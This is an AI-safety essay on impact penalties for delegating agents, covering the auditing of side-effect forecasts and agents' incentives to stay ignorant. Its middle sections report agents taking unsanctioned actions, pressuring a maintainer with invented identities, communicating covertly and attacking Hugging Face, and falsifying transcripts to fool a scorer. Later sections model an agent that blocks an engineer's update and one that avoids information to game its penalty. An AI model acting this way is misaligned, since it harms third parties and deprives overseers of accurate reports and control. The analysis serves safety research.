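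| AI purchasing assistant cancels another site's order | 6 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Night guard leaves the gate open | 4 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Clerk forgets to record the part | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Every forecast equals the average of the two observed rates, so checking overall frequencies would show no error for any recipient. But the model predicts no change in response to the wording in any row, while the true changes are 0.28, 0.40, 0.10 and −0.20.

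Let $\Delta_i$ be the observed change for recipient $i$, $\hat\Delta_i$ the predicted change and $w_i$ the size of the side effect. The weighted error is

$$E = \sum_i w_i\, \big|\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i\big|$$

which is $2.8 + 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 5.8$ for this model and 0 for a perfect one. The absolute value keeps the clerk, who is more careful after an urgent message, from offsetting the others.

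The weights can change which of two models has the lower error. A model that is wrong only about the contractor has an average unweighted error of 0.07 per recipient, and a model that is wrong only about the purchasing assistant has 0.10. With the weights, their errors are 2.8 and 2.4, so the second model is better for an impact penalty.

An auditor can find a complete blind spot with few trials. With 25 messages of each kind, the contractor's change of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is small enough to rule out zero. Checking a roughly correct forecast takes far more trials. The maintenance agent sends the urgent message if it expects a change of less than 0.25, and the auditor would need about a thousand messages of each kind to tell 0.28 from 0.25.

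### Realistic responses and accurate changes

Language models are an obvious tool for forecasting how people react to messages, and researchers often judge them by how realistic their simulated responses are. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether realistic responses indicate accurate estimates of treatment effects, which are the changes in people's responses that an intervention produces. Computing an impact penalty requires estimating this kind of change.

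Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries took part in 11 interventions about climate change, such as reading about the scientific consensus. Three language models received the profiles of real participants and predicted their beliefs, their support for climate policies and how much they would do for the environment, all on scales of 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions fitted to real responses. The models' average error in predicting individual responses was only 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their error in predicting treatment effects was 2.10 times that of the regressions, at around 9 points instead of 4.

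Choosing a prompt by its realism made predictions of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji picked prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, since a designer often has no data on the effects of a new intervention. The most realistic prompt, which showed the model answers from similar people, increased the error about treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's forecasts of action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from people's values and beliefs to their behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but choosing by realism did not reliably select it.

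An auditor of the maintenance agent could easily make the same mistake. If most of the orders in the records are routine, the model that best reproduces the records may not be the best at predicting the effect of the phrase "whatever it takes".

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to persuade people in the opposite direction. The predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions showed no consistent pattern. One reason may be that the models tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between the two was only 0.11 among real people, but ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulated data, depending on the prompt. Instructing a model to assume a weaker link improved its predictions of action for one intervention and made them much worse for another.

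This suggests adding a reversed message to the test. The auditor can compare "whatever it takes" with "only if it's no trouble" and check whether the forecast of what the contractor will do changes in the right direction. Checking only the forecast of how he will feel about the order is not enough, because a penalty for side effects depends mainly on what he does.

The three models in the study were small and already dated in 2026, so better models may not make errors as large. The difference between the two kinds of accuracy still applies to better models, and it affects how to read more favourable results. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes earlier work that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This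 result is impressive, but it covers answers to fixed questions rather than changes in behaviour.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of real responses in studies it had not seen. A designer with records of past reactions could train a model on them in the same way, but should still check the predicted changes separately.

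### Assuming that people are rational and well informed

A language model can also be systematically wrong about people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of 2024 to predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each of the 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

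More capable models tended to assume that people are more rational. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation between a model's predictions and the rational choice was 0.57 for the small version of Llama 3 and 0.80 for a larger one. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its answers were closer to what people had chosen.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and human participants inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, and their inferences had a correlation of 0.97. An auditor may well share the model's mistakes, which is a reason not to audit a world model by judging whether its forecasts sound plausible.

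*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) later reran experiments from operations management with language models. The models' biases matched the known ones in direction but not in size, and their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's. When forecasting the next day's demand from past figures in one task, every model reacted less to recent changes than people did, which resembles a partial blind spot.

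*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that language models cannot stand in for people in strategic games. The models divide money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, and such differences persist across model generations and prompting methods. They could distort the forecasts of a world model that predicts a person's reaction by having a language model play that person. The language model might play the contractor as too fair to strip another customer's machine, which would make the reported penalty too low. If it played him as too rational, and stripping the machine were the cheapest way to earn his fee, the penalty could be too high. The auditor therefore can't assume that the errors all shift the penalty in the same direction.

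Another common mistake is to assume that people know what the model knows. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, the crisps in a can are mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

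GPT-5, the newest of the 21 models in the study, correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about what people knew, but only 64.4% of those about what they would do next. Guessing would give 50%. o1-preview predicted behaviour best, at 84.1%. GPT-5 scored 40.0% on whether the behaviour was reasonable. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control, although he does not know the snake is there.

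This kind of mistake causes an impact penalty to miss harm. Suppose the agent has information that a customer will need the idle machine on Monday, but the contractor doesn't. If the model assumes that the contractor has this information too, it will predict that he leaves the machine alone, and the penalty for the message will be close to 0.

Gu and colleagues improved models' predictions of behaviour by putting the model's own answer about what the person knew into the prompt before asking what the person would do. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% and GPT-4o's from 49.5% to 82.8%. Asking the models to think step by step helped less, with scores of 77.2% and 62.8%. A designer can apply the first method by having the world model predict what each recipient knows and then use that prediction to forecast the reaction. The auditor can test this by sending the same message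 to informed and uninformed recipients and checking that the forecasts differ correctly.

### Forecasts by the newest models

Results for the newest models are much better. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well language models could forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, from researchers' preregistered plans. The models had no web access, and Vivalt used only results that first became public after each model's reported knowledge cutoff. The full sample has 1,459 forecasting questions from 36 papers.

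The benchmarks include a forecaster that always predicts an effect of zero. A background model of people would predict the same, so this is a good benchmark for an impact penalty too. Vivalt also corrects for chance variation in the experiments. If $f$ is the forecast, $\hat\tau$ the reported effect and $SE$ its standard error, the corrected squared error is

$$(f - \hat\tau)^2 - SE^2$$

Without this correction, even a perfect forecast would seem to have an error. These are the corrected averages for 538 questions from 19 papers released since May 2026, with effects in standard deviations of the outcome. The last column shows how much smaller the error is than for a constant forecast of zero:

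| Forecaster | Corrected mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0383 | – |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0323 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0245 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0162 | 58% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0160 | 58% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0148 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 | 62% |

The newest models can clearly predict something about how interventions change behaviour. The large improvement is from GPT-5.1 to the other models, though Vivalt notes that the differences between models are not always statistically significant.

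This result looks very different from Li and Ji's, but the two studies differ in method as well as in the age of the models. Li and Ji had models simulate individual people and calculated the effect from the simulated responses, whereas Vivalt asked models for the effect directly. The comparison doesn't show which difference matters more, but it is easy to try both methods on the same world model and keep the one with the lower error.

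The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. They were wider for effects that were harder to predict. A designer who wants a cautious penalty without assuming the worst about every message could base the penalty on the upper end of the range, which would be close to the central forecast for a routine order and well above it for an unusual one.

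Vivalt's results are weaker evidence about large reactions by single people. Without the urgent message, the contractor strips a machine in 2% of cases. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$, and an increase of 0.28 is an effect of two standard deviations. In the full sample since May 2026, always predicting zero had an uncorrected mean squared error of 0.0400, so a typical effect was around 0.2 standard deviations, a tenth of the contractor's reaction. Vivalt reports that a few outlier papers account for much of the models' error, so models that predict well on average may still predict an unusually strong reaction badly.

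The models also worked from detailed research plans, and their forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. An agent about to send a one-line message may know much less about the recipient.

### Stand-ins for real people

An auditor can't pressure a real contractor to see whether he strips a customer's machine. The auditor can instead describe the situation to people and ask what he would do, but their predictions may be unreliable. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared predictions of how people would respond in a programme for changing health behaviour. Data generated by language models were as useful as predictions from human raters, but both differed from what people really did. The paper attributes this to the gap between imagining a behaviour and carrying it out. Some raters also said they would have needed to know more about the people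 in the scenarios.

A better test is a staged job in which contractors who have agreed to take part work with dummy machines and don't know which message they will receive. They may still be more careful than usual because they know somebody is watching, so the test could underestimate the damage.

Another substitute is a computer model of a person. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) used one in a version of Overcooked, a game in which players cook together in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained only with copies of themselves, or with other artificial partners, did very well with those partners. When paired with a simple model trained to imitate human players, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same pattern appeared with real people but was weaker, so the test with the model had overstated the benefit of designing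 agents this way.

The paper also tested an agent that planned its moves around a model of its partner. This helped only if the agent had the exact model that controlled the partner. The same problem may arise if an auditor builds a simulated contractor from the same data as the agent's world model. The agent's forecasts will look accurate because the two models agree, but both may be wrong about the real contractor.

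*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also used Overcooked and tested its agents with both imitation models and people. It trained agents with a variety of partners and checked whether those partners developed different habits in the same situation. Each of 73 participants played a game with each of six kinds of agent in random order. The paper reports that its method coordinated better with new human partners than earlier methods did. This is encouraging for designers who lack data about particular people, but a score in a cooperative game doesn't measure how well an agent foresees side effects.

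### Predicting other AI systems

An auditor can test an AI system by running a copy of it. This takes more effort than asking the system what it would do, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that such answers are poor predictions. The study measured how often language models flipped their behaviour, then compared several ways of predicting these rates.

When asked directly, the models always predicted that their own flip rate would be 0%. In effect, each had a background model of itself. When the models saw the exact test items first, their predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with the measured rates. A simple average of other models' behavior had a higher correlation, 0.37, although it used no information from the model being predicted.

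An agent that predicts its delegates' reactions by asking another copy of itself how it would react is therefore likely to be wrong. Measured data from similar systems is better, but a correlation of 0.37 leaves most of the variation unexplained. If the purchasing assistant in the invented table matters to the penalty, the auditor should run it instead of predicting what it will do.

The test must use the deployed version, with the same instructions and tools, and the auditor should repeat it after every update. If the agent deals with several copies of one system, the auditor should also run them together, because separate tests would not show how often they react the same way.

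### Comparing forecasts with outcomes in operation

Tests before deployment cover only the recipients and wordings that the auditor thought of. After deployment, the operator can record each forecast and the reaction that follows. Suppose the average model puts the chance of a stripped machine at 0.05, but the true chance after an urgent message is 0.30. About three of the first ten urgent messages will lead to a stripped machine. If the forecast were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 1%. Ten urgent messages are therefore enough to cast doubt on the forecast, provided that the auditor looks at them separately from other messages.

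The agent sends only messages that it expects to do little damage, so the records leave out cases where the model predicted more. Suppose each of ten contractors has a 0.30 chance of stripping a machine, and the model's estimate is 0.20 for five of them and 0.40 for the other five. The average estimate is correct, but the agent messages only the first five. The records will then contain forecasts of 0.20 and an actual rate of around 0.30, but none of the overestimates. They also can't show what would have happened if the agent had said nothing. Where the possible damage is small, the operator can collect some of the missing data by sometimes choosing at random between two wordings, or between sending and not sending.

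According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has urged AI companies to systematically log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. Two investigations in 2026 show how much such records would have to cover.

The first was by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

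AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and urges caution in interpreting the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. It is also unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

This was an attempted delegated effect, because the code could enter the project only if the maintainer approved it. The maintainer refused, so a record of outcomes alone would show no effect. But AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, and an accurate forecast before the attempt would have included some chance of approval. An operator should therefore record attempts to influence people as well as the results.

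The case also shows that the first step of the test is hard to complete. The exercise took place on a simulated network, so a list of affected people based on its design would not have included a software maintainer. One agent also publicly offered to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. The operator needs to compare the list with what the agents actually contact, and add to it as the agents work.

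The second investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was done for METR and examined a larger incident at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and that their data omit some of the activity.

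One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

A world model that forecasts only direct recipients leaves out the later stages of chains like this. If an agent gives work to three others, each of them involves three more, and each of those does the same, $3 + 9 + 27 = 39$ other agents are at work, but the forecast covers only the first three. The auditor can test for this by following an assignment through every stage and comparing the total effect with the forecast.

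Both incidents are evidence that agents can act through people and other AI systems. Neither is an example of an impact penalty failing, because the agents were not under one.

In the OpenAI case, some agents looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own work because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An operator should therefore store forecasts and outcomes where the agents cannot change them, and get the outcomes from a source other than the agents, such as the customer whose machine is missing a part.

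## Working out whether the agent gains by staying ignorant

A blind spot may be an accident of training, or the agent may score higher because of it. An auditor needs to know which, because an agent that scores higher because of a blind spot has a reason to avoid the facts that would remove it. To find out, the auditor works out the value of information, which is how much the agent's expected score changes if it learns a fact before it chooses. The agent has a reason to look for the fact if the value is positive, a reason to avoid it if the value is negative, and no reason to look if the value is zero.

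Suppose the maintenance agent is about to use a contractor it has never dealt with. Half of all contractors are careless and strip a machine with probability 0.58 after an urgent message. The other half are careful and do so with probability 0.02, with or without the message. The average after a message is still 0.30. As before, fetching the part scores 2.5, sending the message scores 5 before the penalty, and the penalty is $10 \times (\hat p - 0.02)$ with $\lambda = 1$. The agent can first read the contractor's references, which reveal which kind he is, without lowering its score.

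### A penalty that uses everything the agent knows

Without the references, the message has a penalty of 2.8 and scores 2.2, so the agent fetches the part, which scores 2.5. If the agent reads the references and the contractor is careless, the penalty is 5.6 and the message scores $-0.6$, so the agent still fetches the part. If he is careful, the penalty is 0 and the message scores 5. The expected score with the references is therefore $(2.5 + 5)/2 = 3.75$, and the value of information is $3.75 - 2.5 = +1.25$.

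In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected score of an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the best action. Let $U(a, \theta)$ be the score of action $a$ if the world is in state $\theta$, and let $X$ be the fact that the agent could learn. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid X]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

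Let $a^*$ be the best action for an agent that hasn't learned the fact $X$. An agent that has learned $X$ can still choose $a^*$, so its expected score is at least $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*,\theta) \mid X]$ for every value of $X$. Averaged over all values of $X$, this lower bound equals $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*,\theta)]$, the score the agent expected before learning $X$, so learning $X$ can't lower its expected score on average. The averaging step requires the score to depend on the action and the state of the world, and not on what the agent knows.

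An agent with a reason to find something out may do so in harmful ways. The maintenance agent would give up as much as 1.25 to learn what kind of contractor it has, so it might read his private messages. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. An impact penalty discourages this only if it counts the interrogation as an effect.

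### No reason to look

With a background model, the agent makes the same forecast after every message and for every contractor. The message scores 5 whether or not the agent reads the references, so reading them gains it nothing, and even a slight delay is enough reason not to. But the agent has no reason to resist if an operator gives it the references or a better model.

A model can have the same effect if its forecasts have the right average but the wrong spread. Suppose it has no variable for how contractors differ, so it forecasts 0.30 for everybody when the true figure is 0.58 for some and 0.02 for others. An agent looks for a fact only if, under its model, the answer could change its choice. This agent therefore sees nothing to gain from the references, always fetches the part, and gives up 1.25 on every job.

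An agent also gains by asking only if the answer is worth the trouble of getting it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink. It can judge their age by appearance or ask for ID. If the robot is rewarded for correct wristbands and penalized for hassling people, its best policy in the paper's model is to go by appearance and never ask.

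### A penalty from a separate model

Now suppose the agent plans using the fact that half of all contractors are careless, but a separate, coarser model computes the penalty. This model looks up the contractor's file and outputs 0 if the file is empty. The agent fills the file by reading the contractor's references.

If the agent doesn't look, the message scores 5. If it looks, it gets 2.5 from a careless contractor's job and 5 from a careful one's, or 3.75 on average. The value of information is now $-1.25$:

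| Model behind the penalty | Score without references | Score with references | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent knows | 2.5 | 3.75 | +1.25 |
| Background model | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate model, 0 until someone looks | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |

Good's theorem doesn't apply to the separate model because the averaging step fails. The reported penalty for the message is 0 before the agent looks but averages $(5.6 + 0)/2 = 2.8$ after it looks. With an accurate penalty, the ignorant agent's message would score 2.2, which is worse than fetching the part.

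The separate model doesn't have to report exactly 0. If it reports a penalty of $r$ while the file is empty, the message scores $5 - r$, and ignorance pays whenever

$$5 - r > 3.75, \quad \text{that is, if } r < 1.25 \text{ or } \hat p < 0.145$$

The average model's estimate of 0.05 is well below this threshold, and the agent would lose 0.95 by reading the references. At an estimate of 0.20, the agent would still send the message if it had no references, because it stops delegating only at 0.27. But the message would score only 3.2, so the agent would gain 0.55 by reading the references. A designer can therefore remove the agent's motive to stay ignorant by reducing the error in the penalty's forecasts, even if some error remains.

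A designer might have good reasons for a separate model, such as making the penalty easier to inspect or keeping models of people out of it. Everitt and colleagues describe a drawback in a related setting, where an agent can tamper with the information its reward is based on. If the agent plans with the same information, tampering also harms its planning, so it has less reason to tamper. If the reward has its own source of information, tampering no longer harms planning, and the net incentive to tamper is stronger. Similarly, an agent that plans with one model and is scored by another can leave gaps in the second without harming its planning.

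Naiff and Goel expect an agent to have an even greater incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward signal, because a lower penalty also helps it reach its goals in the real world. This is plausible even for an agent with a single model, if the false belief is selective. Believing that contractors never strip machines doesn't hinder the maintenance agent's own task, because the part arrives either way, whereas believing that contractors never read messages would hinder it greatly.

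The agent with the separate model may look mistaken about contractors even though it isn't. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* uses a coin toss to show how an agent that isn't mistaken can act like one that is. One agent is certain the coin will land tails. Another is unsure, but gets a fixed reward if the coin lands heads, however it bets. Both will bet on tails at any odds. Similarly, an auditor who sees only that the maintenance agent sends urgent messages to careless contractors can't tell whether the agent doesn't know about such contractors or isn't penalized for them.

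### Finding the motive in a diagram

An auditor can look for such motives before working out any numbers. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

They state a useful rule about these diagrams. If every path from some fact to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence that fact is to make it more informative about something else. When the penalty depends on what happens to the machine, the references affect the score by one route:

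- references → the agent's choice → the machine → penalty

This passes through the agent's choice, so the rule applies. The separate model adds another route:

- references → contractor's file → penalty

No action of the agent lies between the references and the penalty here, so the agent may have a reason to keep the file empty. Everitt and colleagues point out that an arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out a motive but not establish one. In this example, the value of $-1.25$ establishes that the agent has the motive.

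Other work defines the different kinds of motive precisely. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an observation material if making it unobservable would reduce the expected utility the agent can attain. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the value of information as the same idea extended to facts the agent doesn't yet observe. By Carey's definition, the references are material for the agent whose penalty uses everything it knows, but not for the agent with the separate model, which is better off without them.

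*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a test for whether a fact must influence the decision of an agent that acts as well as possible. For a diagram with one decision, three things have to hold:

1. The decision can affect the reward.
2. The fact can affect something the agent observes.
3. That observation carries information about the reward beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations already provide.

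If any of these conditions fails, at least one optimal policy does not depend on the fact. When the penalty uses a background model, the references give the agent no further information about its score, so the third condition fails. An auditor can establish this from the structure alone, without knowing any probabilities.

### A penalty that rises with knowledge

AUP can reward ignorance even if its world model is accurate and the planner uses the same one. The argument doesn't seem to have been published for impact penalties, but it needs only the absolute value in the formula. Let $Y$ be the change that an action causes in the value of an auxiliary goal, which may depend on facts that the agent doesn't know. AUP averages over those facts first and then takes the absolute value, so the penalty for that goal is $|\mathbb{E}[Y]|$. If the agent learns the facts before it acts, the penalty becomes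 $|Y|$, and its expected size is $\mathbb{E}|Y|$. For any random quantity,

$$|\mathbb{E}[Y]| \le \mathbb{E}|Y|$$

because positive and negative values cancel on the left but not on the right. Learning can therefore raise the expected penalty for a given action or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

Suppose the agent wants to borrow a forklift, worth 3 to its task, from the manager of a neighbouring site. She will lend it, but the request will also change how she treats the agent. She will either open her storeroom to it permanently, which raises the value of an auxiliary goal by 4, or bar it from her site afterwards, which lowers that value by 4. The two reactions are equally likely, so the penalty is $|0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 4| = 0$, and asking scores 3. If a colleague first tells the agent how she will react, the penalty is 4 either way. Asking would then score $-1$, so the agent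 does not ask and scores 0, which is 3 less than it scores without the information.

Even a hint brings a large penalty. If the colleague is right three times out of four, the expected change after hearing him is $+2$ or $-2$, so the penalty is 2 and the agent scores only 1 by asking.

The test of predicted changes wouldn't find anything wrong with this agent, because the average change in the goal's value is 0 and the model predicts 0. Yet the request always has a large effect on what the agent can do. An auditor can see this effect only by looking at the spread of the reactions as well as their average.

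The agent's motive to stay ignorant disappears if all the possible reactions push the value in the same direction. A stripped machine can only count as a loss, so the penalty for the urgent message is 2.8 before the agent reads the references and 2.8 on average afterwards. Relative reachability counts only losses, but it has a weaker version of the same problem if it compares expected reachabilities. Scored that way, the loss in the forklift example is 0 before the agent learns anything. Afterwards it has a 50% chance of being 4, so it averages 2.

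The order of the two operations is responsible. In Naiff and Goel's version of the twenty-billion-questions penalty, the expectation is outside the measure of distance, so the size of each possible difference comes first and the average second. With that order, asking for the forklift costs 4 whether or not the agent knows how the manager will react. (Changing the order has its own costs, which matter for redesigning the penalty.)

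Nayebi's 2025 version of AUP compares the assistant's beliefs before it acts with its beliefs after the human's reply. This would cause a more direct problem if the assistant could ask questions, because it could be penalized just for learning the answer. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 1 if a storeroom is stocked and 0 if it is empty, and the assistant thinks the two equally likely. If it asks and somebody tells it which is true, its expected value for the goal moves from 0.5 to either 1 or 0. The penalty is 0.5 in both cases, although nothing in the storeroom has changed.

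### Whether an agent can expect its own penalty to rise

Turner's defense of AUP's consistency seems to contradict this argument. He noted that the agent never expects to update its model in any particular direction, which is true of any agent that follows the rules of probability. Before the colleague speaks, the agent gives each of the manager's reactions a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, one has a probability of 1 and the other 0, so each reaction's probability still averages 0.5 over what the colleague might say. The expected change in the goal's value is 0 before and $+4$ or $-4$ afterwards, which also averages to 0.

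But the penalty is the absolute value of that change, so it rises from 0 to 4 in both cases. An agent can therefore predict that its penalty will rise even if it can't predict which way its forecast will move.

The scaling in Turner's original proposal works in the same direction. The agent repeatedly recomputes the unit of impact and divides the penalty by the smallest non-zero figure so far. Suppose that figure is 0.5, and an observation would change the latest estimate to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal odds. The smallest figure would then fall to 0.4 or stay at 0.5. An unscaled penalty of 0.25, which is 0.5 after scaling, would rise to 0.625 or stay at 0.5. The scaled penalty would average about 0.56, so the agent has a small reason to avoid the observation.

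The agent is being consistent when it avoids the colleague, since it does so because it correctly foresees how it would score its actions after hearing from him. It also has a reason to send the request quickly, because under a stepwise baseline it computes the penalty when it acts and doesn't recompute it later. Learning how the manager reacts after sending the request therefore adds no penalty.

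*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) has terms for the difference between this motive and the one created by the separate model. The paper is about agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it. It defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if the result depends only on the environment, and as riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected result. Some processes are unriggable but still influenceable, and according to the paper, these allow some undesirable kinds of manipulation.

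The file on the contractor is riggable in this sense. The penalty's estimate of a stripped machine is 0.02 if the agent doesn't look and 0.30 on average if it does, so the agent can lower the expected estimate by leaving the file empty. The forklift agent can't shift its expected forecast, but it can choose how much to learn before it acts, and the absolute value makes that choice worth 3. A designer who checks only that the agent can't bias its forecasts will miss this incentive.

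The concert robot is perhaps the closest published example of an agent that gains by not checking. Later in the evening it works at the bar, where it earns a reward for serving people who have wristbands. If it maximizes the sum of both rewards, the best policy in the paper's model is to give everybody a wristband. The robot could have asked for ID, but that would only have reduced its sales. A human checks one attendee in a hundred and corrects any mistakes, and the robot loses reward for each one, but in this example the penalty isn't enough to change its behaviour.

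### Rewards that depend on beliefs

When an agent computes an impact penalty with its own model, its reward depends on what it believes. Economists have long studied people whose welfare depends on their beliefs, and such people can have good reason to refuse free information. In AI safety, the closest formal treatment is Everitt and colleagues' analysis of belief-based rewards.

Those rewards are meant to prevent a kind of cheating. An agent that is rewarded for diamonds it can see might tape a picture of a diamond to its camera. If the reward depends instead on how many diamonds the agent believes there are, the picture doesn't increase the reward, because the agent knows it is a picture. But the reward then depends on the agent's predictive model, which the agent may be able to influence.

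Everitt and colleagues find that an agent's incentive to influence its future models depends on how it plans for changes to its model. It may have a reason to preserve the present model if it takes into account that it will later act on a changed one. If it plans as though it would use the present model to choose all its later actions, it has no reason to influence future models, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

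Suppose an engineer plans to update the model in the maintenance agent's penalty tonight to include what kind of contractor will do next week's job. Under the current model, sending the message scores 5 and fetching the part scores 2.5. An agent that foresees the update expects to fetch the part half of the time, for an average score of 3.75, so blocking the update would raise its expected score by 1.25. An agent that ignores the update in its planning expects 5 whether or not the engineer goes ahead, so it does not interfere with her.

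The agent's incentive to stay ignorant also depends on which model scores the later action. Suppose the message were worth 9 instead of 5. Even with a careless contractor, it would score $9 - 5.6 = 3.4$, still more than fetching the part, so the update wouldn't change what the agent does. If the agent scores next week's message with today's model, the message scores 9 in every case and the agent has no reason to block the update. If the agent expects to be scored by whichever model is in place next week, the update lowers its expected score from 9 to $(3.4 + 9)/2 = 6.2$. It then has a reason to block the update, even though the update would change only the penalty.

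The reassuring result about agents that ignore changes to the model covers only the predictive model, not the references. An agent can leave that model unchanged and still choose which observations to feed it, which affects the resulting beliefs and therefore the reward. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may game a belief-based reward by entering belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. A simple example is an empty file that the penalty counts as "no effect".

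### Chosen ignorance and trained ignorance

So far the agent has been a planner that compares its expected score with and without the references. To do this, it has to foresee that reading them would raise its penalty. That requires a representation of how its own penalty works, which many agents don't have.

Training can produce the same behaviour without such foresight. Suppose the agent reads the references with probability $\ell$, and its training reward includes the penalty from the separate model. Its average reward is $5 - 1.25\,\ell$, so every update that increases this average makes reading less likely. If $\ell$ is a logistic function of one parameter, and each update moves that parameter by 0.1 times the exact gradient, $\ell$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in about 200 updates. The agent doesn't need to represent the penalty or consider what the references might contain. Everitt and colleagues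 allow for this when they say that a system might pursue an instrumental goal without advanced causal reasoning.

Whether the agent gains by staying ignorant depends on the penalty used in training. If the training reward includes an accurate penalty, an agent that looks earns 3.75 and one that doesn't earns at most 2.5, so training favours looking. An auditor therefore needs to know which model computed the penalty during training, even if the deployed agent uses a better one.

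When a world model leaves out reactions only because they are rare, the agent gains nothing from the omission. It can gain if the designer trains the world model and the policy together on the penalized score, because training can then change the forecasts directly to raise that score. For example, the contractor has a 0.30 probability of stripping a machine. If the forecast falls from 0.30 to 0.02, the agent switches from fetching the part, which scores 2.5, to sending the message, which scores 5. With one such occasion in 1,000 steps, the average gain is 0.0025 per step, while the wrong forecast adds only about 0.0006 nats per step to the prediction loss. If the designer gives one nat the same weight as one unit of score, the gain is about four times the added loss, so the wrong forecast improves the combined objective.

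Learning algorithms may also differ in whether they protect an existing model. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard methods. SARSA updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, so later changes to the agent affect the estimates, and some variants may learn to take such changes into account. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action they currently rate best, so it may naturally ignore such changes. Everitt and colleagues treat these findings as only suggestive, and their own analysis is of agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form when data collection and learning are separate, but don't work out the details.

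For an auditor, the two origins differ mainly in where the evidence would be. A planner that chooses ignorance has to represent what it is avoiding, so its reasoning may contain traces of this. If training shaped the agent to avoid finding out, its reasoning may contain no such traces, and only its behaviour would show the avoidance.

### How much a competent delegator has to know

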